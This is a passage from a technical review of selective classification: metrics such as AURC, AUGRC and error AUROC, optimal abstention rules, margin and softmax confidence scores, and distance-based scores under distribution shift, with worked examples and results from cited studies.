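The steep weighting can reverse a comparison. Take two rankings of three correct predictions and two errors:

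| Ranking, most confident first | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, correct, correct, correct, wrong | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.240 |
| correct, wrong, wrong, correct, correct | 0.333 | 0.413 | 0.280 |

The ranking that starts with an error has fewer pairs in the wrong order, three against four, but its AURC is worse.

Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 when they compared the confidence score that Deep Gamblers learns with the entropy of the averaged dropout outputs, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better error AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones did most of the damage to its AURC. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the method's worse AURC was partly due to mistakes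 in the dataset.

### Five requirements and a replacement for AURC

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its predictions. Error AUROC depends only on the ranking.
- If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the metric should improve. AURC fails this, as the two rankings in the table show.
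- Its measure of ranking quality should have a simple meaning, such as the share of pairs in the right order. AURC and e-AURC fail.
- It should work for any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities. Two common measures of probability forecasts, the log loss and the Brier score, do not.
- It should allow other measures of error besides right and wrong, for example when classes are very unequal in size. Error AUROC requires a yes-or-no label.

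They proposed AUGRC because it meets all five. It has a direct relation to accuracy $a$ and the error AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This formula is for a continuous curve, so it gives 0.12 instead of 0.16 for the five-prediction example, but the gap shrinks as the test set grows. The first part comes from bad ranking and the second from having errors at all. The sum falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises.

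For a fixed classifier, the formula also implies that AUGRC and error AUROC rank confidence scores in the same order. The dispute between AURC and AUGRC is therefore about whether the most confident errors deserve extra weight. Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk describes predictions the system has already accepted, which is useful to a patient who has received one, but that a general comparison should count every input the system processes. AURC has some merit for an operator who answers only the most confident tenth of inputs, because that operator depends heavily on the top of the ranking, where no threshold in that range will catch the errors. When the operating range is known, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over that range alone.

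Three of the researchers who developed AUGRC had also worked on the earlier study by Jaeger and colleagues that recommended AURC as the primary metric. To test how much switching metrics affected the rankings, they and their colleagues reused that study's benchmark, with 13 confidence scores on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue scans and a set of ImageNet classes grouped into broader ones. They ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three top-ranked scores on five of the six datasets.

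Some of the changes in rank were between nearly tied scores. On the grouped ImageNet classes, the MSP from a single run ranked seventh by AURC and fourth by AUGRC, while the MSP averaged over dropout runs went from fourth to seventh, although their AUGRC values were 0.00686 and 0.00689. On the full test sets, without resampling, the same score or tied group of scores came first under both metrics on all six datasets. Traub and colleagues found the rankings stable across resamples of the test images, but resampling does not capture variation between training runs, and there were only two runs on the grouped ImageNet classes. The choice of metric therefore matters most when scores are nearly tied, which is common in this literature.

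### Results on mixed test sets

When a test mixes ordinary and shifted inputs, the metrics depend heavily on how many of each it includes. In the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, the MSP of a CIFAR-10 classifier has an AURC of 0.429 when the new classes are house numbers and 0.226 when they are CIFAR-100 classes. House numbers have the worse score even though they resemble the training classes much less, but they also make up more of the mixture. The house-number test set has 26,032 images and the CIFAR-100 one has 10,000, so after ID errors are removed, as the protocol requires, new classes make up about 75% of the first mixture and 54% of the second.

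Even a perfect score would have an AURC of about 0.41 on the first mixture and 0.18 on the second, by the formula for $\text{AURC}^*$. The MSP's excess AURC is therefore about 0.02 for house numbers and 0.04 for CIFAR-100, so it is closer to perfect on house numbers despite its higher AURC there.

Error AUROC has a similar problem. If all the correct predictions are ID, the AUROC on a mixture is the average of the AUROCs for ID errors and new-class errors, weighted by the number of each. Suppose score A gets 0.85 on ID errors and 0.75 on new classes, while score B gets 0.70 and 0.95. Score A has the higher AUROC if new classes cause fewer than about 43% of the errors, and score B does if they cause more. Each result is correct only for its own mixture. Reporting the two AUROCs separately avoids this problem, and metrics such as DS-F1 and DS-AURC go further by evaluating systems that keep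 separate scores for errors and unfamiliar inputs.

Mixing can also hide a shift. Heng and Soh combine ImageNet with each of its variants before computing their results. If they pool all of ImageNetV2 with the whole validation set, five in six images are ordinary ImageNet images. That would help explain why the AURC of the MSP on one network, EVA, rises only from 0.0332 to 0.0385, and this small change is weak evidence of how well the MSP performs on ImageNetV2 alone.

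### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions are correct, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. The metrics above don't measure calibration because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Calibration and good ranking can each exist without the other. If all five predictions in the original example had a score of 0.6, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because three out of five are right, but they would not help anyone decide which predictions to refuse. If a classifier gave three correct predictions scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and two wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95, the ranking would be perfect but the scores would be very badly calibrated.

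An operator who only needs a rule for abstaining can use labelled examples to find the score threshold that gives an acceptable error rate, though that rate may not hold on new data. This doesn't require reading the scores as probabilities. Calibration matters when someone does read them as probabilities, such as a doctor who sees "80%" next to a diagnosis. It also matters for Chow's cost rule, which compares the probability of being right with a fixed number. The log loss and the Brier score depend on both calibration and the separation of correct from incorrect predictions, so an improvement in either could come from calibration alone.

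Improving calibration can do little for the separation of correct from incorrect predictions, and vice versa. Cattelan and Silva tested post-hoc methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant. This can change how predictions rank by MSP, because it changes how much the less likely classes count. Choosing the constant to fit the probabilities to the labels gave the best calibration of the methods tested, but an average NAURC gain of only 0.037, ignoring gains below 0.01. Choosing it to minimise AURC raised the gain to 0.058. Also rescaling each input's logits by their overall size raised the gain to 0.068, but did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes made it worse.

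### Reading the numbers in papers

Most AURC values are small, so papers multiply them by 100 or 1,000, and the scaling can differ between columns of the same table. Papers also differ in their main metric. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use e-AURC because raw AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. They use AUGRC as supporting evidence and error AUROC as a check. The table shows the values from the five-prediction example in each format.

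| Source | Metric | Scale | Example value as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | AURC | × 1,000 | 197 |
| Heng and Soh | AURC | × 100 | 19.7 |
| Heng and Soh | NAURC | none | 0.247 |
| Cattelan and Silva | NAURC | none | 0.247 |
| Traub and colleagues | AUGRC | × 1,000 | 160 |
| Shin and Kim | e-AURC | × 1,000 | 67 |

If the scale of a reported AURC is unclear, the classifier's error rate is usually enough to identify it, because any score that is better than random has an AURC between $\text{AURC}^*$ and the error rate. EVA gets about 11% of ImageNet's validation images wrong, so its AURC should lie between roughly 0.007 and 0.11. Heng and Soh report 3.32 for the MSP. Dividing by 100 gives 0.033, which is in this range, while dividing by 1,000 gives 0.003, which is lower than a perfect score could achieve. Cattelan and Silva consider NAURC gains below 0.003 too small to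 see on a plotted risk-coverage curve.

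## What is the best possible score, and how close does the classifier's own output come?

The best score for deciding when to abstain is the probability that the prediction is correct, given everything the input reveals:

$$\eta(x) = P(f(x) = y \mid x)$$

Suppose an accept rule refuses a group of images on which the classifier errs 10% of the time, and accepts an equally large group on which it errs 30% of the time. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers selective risk. A rule that no such swap can improve must accept every input whose $\eta$ is above some level and refuse every input whose $\eta$ is below it. When many inputs sit exactly at that level, the rule may have to choose among them at random to meet a coverage target.

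Chow's rule applies this ranking to a classifier that always picks the most probable class. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* extends the result to any fixed classifier. It also proves that the same ranking is best whether the operator sets a penalty for abstaining, a ceiling on selective risk or a floor on coverage, and that only the threshold differs. For a coverage or risk target, the threshold depends on how common each kind of input is, but $\eta$ does not. If blurred images become more common while each stays as hard to classify as before, the operator has to reset the threshold but can keep the score.

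Even the best possible score usually falls short of the perfect score that metrics use as a reference. Suppose half the images are sharp and the classifier is right on 99% of them, while the other half are blurred and it is right on 70%. Within each half, nothing in an image shows whether the classifier is wrong on it. The overall error rate is 15.5%. Ranking by $\eta$ puts the sharp images first, so the selective risk at 50% coverage is 1%. But the error AUROC is only 0.78, the highest any score can reach without access to the labels, because the blurred images contain 41% of the correct predictions as well as 97% of the errors.

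*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* also shows that the error rate follows from the rejection rates alone. As the operator raises the error probability that the rule tolerates, each newly accepted input is wrong with that probability, so summing these probabilities gives the expected number of errors. In the example, half the images have a 1% chance of error and half have a 30% chance, so accepting them all gives an expected error rate of 15.5%. An operator who knew $\eta$ could therefore compute selective risk without labels. A network's probabilities only estimate $\eta$, and when those estimates contain errors, separate thresholds for different predicted classes can do better than Chow's single threshold.

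Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break the shortfall from a perfect score into five sources:

- labels that the input does not fully determine, as with the blurred images
- a classifier too simple for the task
- a score that puts inputs in the wrong order
- the limited number of examples
- imperfect training and distribution shift

A new post-hoc score can only correct the order in which predictions are ranked, and the other sources of the gap from a perfect score can be large. On CIFAR-100, a small network fell further short of a perfect score than two larger ones did. On CIFAR images that people had labelled inconsistently, accuracy at a given coverage fell as the disagreement grew.

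### The same ranking as a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh derive the optimal score from the theory of hypothesis testing. They treat "this prediction is correct" and "this prediction is wrong" as two hypotheses about an input. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, gives the best way to choose between two hypotheses with known densities. Here, the best rule accepts an input when

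$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \ge \gamma.$$

Among all rules that refuse the same share of correct predictions, this one accepts the smallest share of errors. Any strictly increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, works equally well because it ranks the inputs in the same order.

This is Chow's ranking in another form. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, Bayes' theorem gives $p_c(x) = p(x)\,\eta(x)/a$ and $p_w(x) = p(x)\,(1-\eta(x))/(1-a)$. Dividing one by the other,

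$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

The input density, $p(x)$, cancels from the ratio. The factor $(1-a)/a$ is the same for every input, and the odds of being right, $\eta/(1-\eta)$, rise with $\eta$, so the ratio does too. In the example, the ratio is about 18 for sharp images and 0.43 for blurred ones.

The lemma therefore gives the same target as Chow's rule, but it suggests another way to reach it, by estimating the two densities. Heng and Soh do this with the feature vectors of training images that the classifier got right and wrong, which gives them two distance-based scores.

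### What the ratio needs to know about a shift

Heng and Soh write that this pair of densities "naturally accounts for distribution shifts" because, by definition, $p_c$ covers every input the classifier gets right and $p_w$ every input it gets wrong, familiar or not. They therefore don't need to treat ID and OOD inputs separately. But the ratio is optimal only for the distribution that $p_c$ and $p_w$ come from.

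If a shift changes only how common each input is, $p(x)$ still cancels and the old ranking remains the best one. But $\eta$ is hard to know for the inputs that have become common. For example, a collection of photographs contains no evidence about how often a classifier is right on paintings, so any estimate for paintings is an extrapolation.

New classes can change the ranking itself. If they make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the densities of ID and new-class inputs, the probability of a correct prediction becomes

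$$\eta_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\eta(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

A classifier of pets and vehicles might be right on 90% of close-ups of fur and 70% of trucks photographed at night, so the close-ups should rank higher. Suppose it also receives photographs of wild animals, which belong to none of its classes. If close-ups of fur are ten times as common among these photographs as among the ID images, and trucks at night never occur among them, the trucks should rank higher once wild animals make up more than about 3% of the inputs. At 10%, the classifier is right on only 43% of the close-ups but still on 70% of the trucks.

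A designer would need to know both $\pi$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ to get this order right in advance, and both are unknown for a future shift. Some methods add a separate OOD term to the score as a stand-in for them.

### When the MSP and the logit margin are optimal

A classifier's own output might already give the best ranking. Heng and Soh prove that the MSP is optimal if the classifier is calibrated.

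Their proof requires more than calibration. It sets the MSP equal to $\eta(x)$ for every input, while calibration only requires the two to match on average over inputs with the same output. In the sharp-and-blurred example, a two-class classifier could give its prediction a probability of 0.845 on every image. It would be calibrated, since 84.5% of its predictions are right, but its error AUROC would be 0.5 when 0.78 is achievable. Calibration makes the MSP the best score that can be computed from the MSP alone, but for it to be the best of all scores, the probability has to be right for each input.

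The other score in their theorem is the gap between the two largest logits, $z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}$. Heng and Soh call it RLog, for raw logits, and Liang and colleagues call it the confidence margin. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities, $p^{(1)}/p^{(2)}$. With two classes, this is exactly the log-odds that the classifier assigns to its prediction. With more, the ratio differs from the odds by a factor that depends on $L$, the total probability of all classes below the top two:

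$$\frac{p^{(1)}}{p^{(2)}} = \frac{p^{(1)}}{1-p^{(1)}}\left(1 + \frac{L}{p^{(2)}}\right)$$

Heng and Soh therefore add the assumption that $L$ is much smaller than $p^{(2)}$. When it isn't, the margin can rank inputs badly even if every probability is exact. For example, if the top class has probability 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, the margin is 1.61. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is only 0.51, although both predictions have a 0.5 chance of being right.

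Heng and Soh support the assumption by citing the high top-5 accuracy of modern networks, which means that the true class is usually among the five most probable. This is weak support because the assumption is about two classes. They accept that real networks often break both assumptions, and offer the theorem to explain why these scores work at all, so experiments are needed to find out which score works better.

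### The scores that use only the logits

All the common output-based scores use the same $K$ logits. The table gives their values for two inputs to a three-class classifier, one with logits (10, 9, 0) and one with (4, 0, 0). Each score is signed so that higher values mean more confidence.

| Score | Formula | (10, 9, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.731 | 0.965 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | −0.583 | −0.177 |
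| DOCTOR | $1 - 1/\sum_k p_k^2$ | −0.648 | −0.074 |
| Confidence margin | $z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}$ | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 10 | 4 |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 10.31 | 4.04 |

*DOCTOR* (2021) bases its score on the sum of squared softmax probabilities, which is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the softmax output match. This score usually ranks inputs almost exactly as the MSP does. With two classes, the four scores at the top of the table always rank inputs in the same order, because each increases with the size of the gap between the two logits.

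Maximum logit and energy reverse the order in the example. Both come from OOD detection, where a high value is supposed to indicate a familiar input. The input with logits (10, 9, 0) has a large top logit, but its second-largest logit is only 1 lower, so the prediction is uncertain. Adding 100 to all three logits would raise both scores by 100 without changing any class probability. Energy equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the MSP, so if two inputs have the same top logit, the one with the less certain prediction gets the higher energy score.

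### How the scale of the logits changes the ranking

The MSP has a weakness of its own, which is that its ranking depends on the scale of the logits. When temperature scaling divides them all by a temperature $T$, the predicted class stays the same, but two inputs can swap places:

| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 0.5$ | Margin at $T = 1$ | Margin at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −10) | 0.881 | 0.982 | 2 | 4 |
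| (2.5, 0, 0) | 0.859 | 0.987 | 2.5 | 5 |

Changing the temperature can change how the MSP ranks two inputs. Suppose one input has logits (2, 0, −10) and another has (2.5, 0, 0). At a temperature of 1, the first has the higher MSP, because the second has two classes 2.5 below its top logit, and together they take more probability than the first input's single class 2 below the top. Lowering the temperature gives the closest class more weight, and below about 0.72 the second input has the higher MSP. The ranking by margin, the gap between the two largest logits, stays the same because every margin is divided by the same temperature.

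Liang and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the rankings of inputs by the MSP, the entropy score and DOCTOR converge to the margin's ranking. At very high temperatures, the MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. Ordinary networks fall between these extremes, with a logit scale that depends partly on arbitrary details of training. Liang and colleagues find this disturbing because a researcher could rescale the logits to make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing any predictions.

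They propose the confidence margin for this reason, though they trace it to a rejection rule in a 1989 handwriting recogniser. They also propose a geometric margin. It divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the final layer, which turns the logit into a distance in feature space. The margin is the gap between the two largest distances.

Liang and colleagues illustrated how the scores differ with points drawn in a plane from four overlapping clouds, one per class, and the best possible linear classifier. At 80% coverage, the classifier abstained mostly on points near the centre, where all four classes meet, when it used the MSP, and on points along the boundaries between neighbouring classes when it used the margin. The margin gave a lower selective risk, and it kept this advantage when they moved every point by a small random amount. With much larger displacements,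 which mixed the classes thoroughly, the advantage disappeared at high coverage.

The softmax was at a disadvantage in this demonstration because Liang and colleagues multiplied the logits by at most 4. Each cloud has a variance of 0.15, so the softmax gives the true class probabilities only if the logits are multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. With that multiplier, the MSP would equal $\eta$ and no score could beat it. The example is therefore better evidence against badly scaled logits than against the MSP itself. The margin's practical advantage is that it doesn't require finding the right scale.

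### Margins on ImageNet and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues also tested the scores on EVA. The table shows the average selective risk in per cent, first over coverages up to 10% and then over all coverages. The mixed set combines ImageNet's validation images with 950,000 corrupted versions of them and far fewer images from new classes, so about 93% of its images are covariate-shifted.

| Score | ID, coverage up to 10% | ID, all coverages | Mixed, coverage up to 10% | Mixed, all coverages |
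|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.16 | 2.39 | 0.34 | 5.43 |
| Geometric margin | 0.27 | 2.43 | 0.48 | 5.43 |
| MSP | 3.20 | 3.38 | 5.21 | 6.56 |
| DOCTOR | 3.22 | 3.40 | 5.24 | 6.61 |
| Negative entropy | 4.28 | 4.04 | 7.04 | 7.61 |
| Maximum logit | 5.53 | 4.57 | 9.53 | 8.33 |
| Energy | 8.13 | 6.90 | 14.1 | 11.8 |

The largest differences are among the most confident predictions. On ordinary images, the average error rate of accepted predictions for coverages up to 10% was about 20 times as high with the MSP as with the confidence margin. With the MSP it was 3.20%, compared with 2.36% for coverages up to 50%, so raising the threshold made the accepted predictions less reliable. When Liang and colleagues mixed ordinary images with only images from new classes, the average error rate for coverages up to 10% was 13.1% with the MSP and 1.04% with the margin.

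The margins again did best overall on three other ImageNet networks, but they had no clear advantage outside ImageNet. Liang and colleagues tested a network that sorts iWildCam photographs, taken of animals by automatic cameras, into 178 classes. After they added photographs from new locations, the average risk over all coverages was 10.0% with the confidence margin and 10.1% with the MSP. Over coverages up to 10%, the MSP was better, at 1.38% against 1.84%. They also tested a language model that sorts Amazon product reviews into five classes by sentiment. With reviews from new users included, the average risk was 13.8% with entropy, 14.0% with the MSP and 14.2% with the confidence margin.

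Maximum logit and energy were inconsistent. They did almost as well as the MSP on the reviews, but on the animal photographs, including those from new locations, their average risks were 27.9% and 34.4%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that margins perform at least as well as softmax-based scores, which fits their results apart from small losses. But the large gains all come from ImageNet networks, and not every ImageNet network shows one. On one that they trained themselves, which had a built-in abstention score, the MSP and the margins performed about equally. How much the margin helps seems to depend on how badly a network's softmax output ranks errors.

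### Repairing a broken confidence score

EVA is not the only accurate network whose MSP ranks its errors badly. *What Can we Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in 2023, and Cattelan and Silva followed up on the finding that many classifiers seemed to have a "broken" confidence score. In EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the 84 classifiers they studied, selective risk rose as coverage became low, as it did in EVA. A less accurate network whose MSP ranks errors well could then be the better selective classifier, because it could reach error rates that the more accurate network did not reach at any coverage.

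Cattelan and Silva asked whether these networks lacked the information needed to rank their errors or whether the MSP failed to extract it. Their simplest post-hoc repair divides the maximum logit by the overall size of the logits for that input:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_p = \left(\sum_{k} |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

They choose $p$ using labelled examples. With $p = 2$, the logits (10, 9, 0) have size 13.45 and a score of 0.74, while (4, 0, 0) have size 4 and a score of 1. The raw maximum logit ranks these two inputs in the opposite order. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither the normalised score nor the margin.

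One can also divide the logits by their size before applying the softmax, which gives each input its own temperature. This improved the average NAURC more than using any single temperature for all inputs.

Normalisation completely removed the fault in the affected networks, so their logits already contained the information. After normalisation, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed with abstention, so an operator choosing among these networks could take the most accurate one.

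Some networks gained nothing because their MSP was already good. These networks tended to produce very confident softmax outputs, whereas the ones that improved tended to be underconfident. The limit that Liang and colleagues derived likely explains the difference. Very confident outputs come from widely separated logits, and when logits are that far apart, the MSP already ranks inputs much as the margin does. When the gaps are smaller, the many unlikely classes affect the ranking more.

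Temperature scaling helped less in Rabanser and Papernot's tests than in Cattelan and Silva's. On CIFAR-100, it improved the calibration of all three networks Rabanser and Papernot tested but left their e-AURC largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced e-AURC the most. Two factors may explain why the studies differ. Rabanser and Papernot chose the temperature for calibration, and Cattelan and Silva also gained less when they did this than when they chose it to minimise AURC. Rabanser and Papernot also tested only a few networks, and a network whose MSP already ranks predictions well has little to gain.

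Other common calibration methods are even less useful for abstaining. Isotonic regression fits an increasing function to the scores, so it cannot move an error below a correct prediction. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, which destroys any useful order among them. Rabanser and Papernot argue that reordering predictions substantially requires more information, such as the disagreement among several networks or the feature vectors inside one.

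They also describe how to measure how much a given confidence score could be improved, by training a second model to predict whether the classifier will be right on each input. If the second model ranks errors better than the score does, the score has missed information in the input or the features. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because a stronger second model might.

The repair still helps under distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva repeated their comparison on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C and found that the networks that gained on ordinary images also gained on the shifted ones. The scores can still be worse on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that a selective classifier's accuracy fell further below that of a perfect score as they increased the severity of corruption in CIFAR-10 images. The shortfall also grew when a cancer detector received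 tissue images from a different hospital.

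## What can internal features or small changes to the input add?

The MSP and the margin each reduce a prediction to one number, and two predictions with the same number can have different chances of being wrong. Researchers can get more information by comparing the image's feature vector with those of training images. They can also run the classifier again, on a slightly altered image or with slightly altered parameters, and see how much its output changes.

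### Distance to the training data

Two distance scores are standard in OOD detection. The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector $h$ with the nearest class centre. As a confidence score, it is

$$s(x) = -\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$'s training images and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how features vary around their class centres.

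The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest of the stored training feature vectors. Heng and Soh scale every vector to length one and take the straight-line distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors and ranks inputs in the same order.

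Both scores give an input higher confidence when it is near training data of any class, whichever class the classifier predicted. Suppose a network had a single feature, with cats centred on 0, dogs on 4, and a typical spread of 1 in each class. An image at 2 is equally far from both centres, so it is as likely to be a cat as a dog. An image at −3 is 3 away from the cats and 7 away from the dogs, so if it shows either animal, it is almost certainly a cat. The Mahalanobis distance still gives the image at 2 higher confidence, because it is closer to its nearest centre.

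On real networks, these distance scores can be worse than guessing. Shin and Kim averaged the error AUROC over 77 shifted test sets derived from ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average was 0.494 for the kNN distance, 0.423 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.854 for the MSP. For a distance score, a value below 0.5 means that errors tended to have smaller distances than correct predictions. The result depends heavily on the network. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.807, still below the MSP's 0.853.

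Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a distance score that takes the predicted class into account. TrustScore first discards the training examples in the sparsest regions of each class, which may be outliers. It then divides the distance to the nearest class that the classifier did not predict by the distance to the class that it did:

$$s(x) = \frac{d(h, \text{nearest other class})}{d(h, \text{predicted class})}$$

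A score below 1 is a warning, because the input lies closer to a class the classifier rejected than to the one it predicted. Jiang and colleagues also allow distances to be measured to the class centres. The score is then 1 for the toss-up in the example and 2.3 for the image at −3, which correctly ranks the toss-up as less trustworthy.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high TrustScore means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means that it probably disagrees. This is weaker than a guarantee about errors, since both classifiers may give the same wrong answer on a badly blurred photograph. In their experiments, TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence when the features had few or a moderate number of dimensions, but it did less well with high-dimensional features. Shin and Kim measured an AUROC of 0.826 for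 TrustScore on ViT-B/16, far above the plain distances but below the MSP.

The labels of nearby training examples can still be useful alongside other signals. *CAFD* (2026), a detector of classifier faults, checks whether an input's nearest training neighbours have the label the classifier predicted. Distance-based measures were among the detector's most influential inputs.

### Distance to past errors

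The likelihood ratio that defines the best possible score compares how common an input is among correct predictions with how common it is among wrong ones. An input's distance to the training data as a whole estimates neither, so Heng and Soh run the classifier on labelled training images, split the images' feature vectors into two groups according to whether the classifier was right or wrong, and measure the input's distance to each group.

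Their Δ-MDS score computes class centres and a covariance matrix for each group. With $D_c$ and $D_w$ as the squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest centre among the correct and the wrong examples,

$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x) = D_w(h) - D_c(h).$$

Their Δ-KNN score uses neighbours instead. If $u_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest correctly classified example and $v_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest misclassified one,

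$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\log v_i - \log u_i\right).$$

An input whose neighbours were all 0.5 away in the correct group and 0.8 away in the wrong group would score $\log 1.6$, or 0.47.

Δ-KNN estimates the likelihood ratio from an input's distances to its neighbours, which are shorter where examples are more common. In $d$ dimensions, if the $k$-th nearest of $N$ examples is at distance $r$, the density there is roughly proportional to $k/(N r^d)$. If this distance is $u$ for correct predictions and $v$ for errors, the ratio of the first density estimate to the second is $(v/u)^d$ times a constant, which ranks inputs in the same order as $\log v - \log u$.

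Heng and Soh prove that this ranking becomes optimal as both groups grow without limit and $k$ grows more slowly. In practice, the feature space has many dimensions and the number of errors is limited, so the proof offers little assurance. Heng and Soh also prove that Δ-MDS is optimal if correct and wrong predictions each follow a normal distribution. But the score they use has a centre for every class, which implies a mixture of normal distributions, and using only the nearest centre approximates the density of that mixture.

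They then add the margin to each score, weighted so that the two are on a similar scale. The table shows the average AURC, multiplied by 100, over four test sets that cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One is ImageNet, and the others mix it with ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch or the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes, while EVA and ResNet-50 are ordinary classifiers.

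| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 |
| Margin | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 | 5.60 | 39.9 |
| kNN distance | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 |
| Δ-MDS | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 |

Separating the errors from the correct predictions greatly improved both distances. But the margin, which needs no training data, did about as well as the delta scores on CLIP and EVA and much better on ResNet-50. Switching from the MSP to the margin gave more than four fifths of the total improvement on CLIP and EVA. Adding a delta score to the margin lowered AURC by a further 0.96 on CLIP, 0.25 on EVA and about 0.4 on ResNet-50.

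Those further gains seem to come from pairing two kinds of information, since pairs of the same kind did clearly worse on CLIP than Δ-KNN with the margin. The two delta scores together had an AURC of 7.46, and the MSP and the margin together had 7.35.

The combinations don't always lower AURC. For ResNet-50 on sketches, the MSP had an AURC of 23.4 and the best combination had 24.1. For CLIP on ImageNet-R, adding Δ-MDS to the margin raised AURC from 0.81 to 1.09.

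Heng and Soh also compare the two stronger classifiers, each with its best score, and report 3.86 for EVA and 5.01 for CLIP. The CLIP figure is an average over seven test sets, but EVA was tested on only four of them, and the other three have fewer classes. On the four shared sets, CLIP averages 6.43, so EVA's lead is 2.57, more than twice the 1.15 in the paper's comparison.

Distance is more useful when the shift brings new classes. When images of new classes from four collections were added to ImageNet, EVA's average AURC was 8.20 with the MSP, 6.80 with the margin and 6.60 with the plain Mahalanobis distance. Δ-MDS reduced it to 5.70, and adding the margin did not lower it further. On CLIP, Δ-KNN plus the margin was again best, at 8.31, compared with 9.73 for the margin alone.

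The gains on text were small. Heng and Soh trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon product reviews. On the shifted test set, the AURC was 13.9 with the MSP, 14.1 with the margin and 13.6 with the best combination, Δ-MDS plus the MSP. On ordinary reviews, that combination lowered the AURC from 12.2 to 11.9.

### Labelled errors and the case for adding scores

The delta scores need labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong, and a network that fits its training data closely may provide few. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), where a simple feature distance did not help, the classifier finished training with an average loss of 0.0068. Each error has a loss of at least 0.69, so the classifier got at most about 1% of its training images wrong. CLIP, by contrast, should get plenty of ImageNet's training images wrong, because it wasn't trained on their labels.

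Heng and Soh tested how many labelled images the method needs, using CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images, where the margin alone has an AURC of 4.83:

| Share of training images used | Δ-KNN plus margin | Δ-MDS plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| 10% | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| 1% | 4.58 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.81 | not applicable |

With 0.1% of the training images, or about one per class, Δ-KNN adds almost nothing to the margin. Δ-MDS fails sooner as the number of examples falls, because it has to estimate two centres for every class. All the examples came from ImageNet's ordinary training images, so applying the scores to sketches or corrupted photographs assumes that errors there have similar features.

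Heng and Soh also support the combinations with a lemma. It writes two scores as the logarithms of likelihood ratios $L_1$ and $L_2$, so that

$$s_1 + \lambda s_2 = \log\left(L_1 L_2^{\lambda}\right).$$

The sum is optimal if the true likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as $L_1 L_2^{\lambda}$, but the lemma assumes this rather than proving it. With $\lambda = 1$, it would hold if the two scores were independent given whether the prediction is correct, which is doubtful for scores from the same network. If both scores were already optimal for the same inputs, they would rank those inputs identically, so adding them would not change the ranking.

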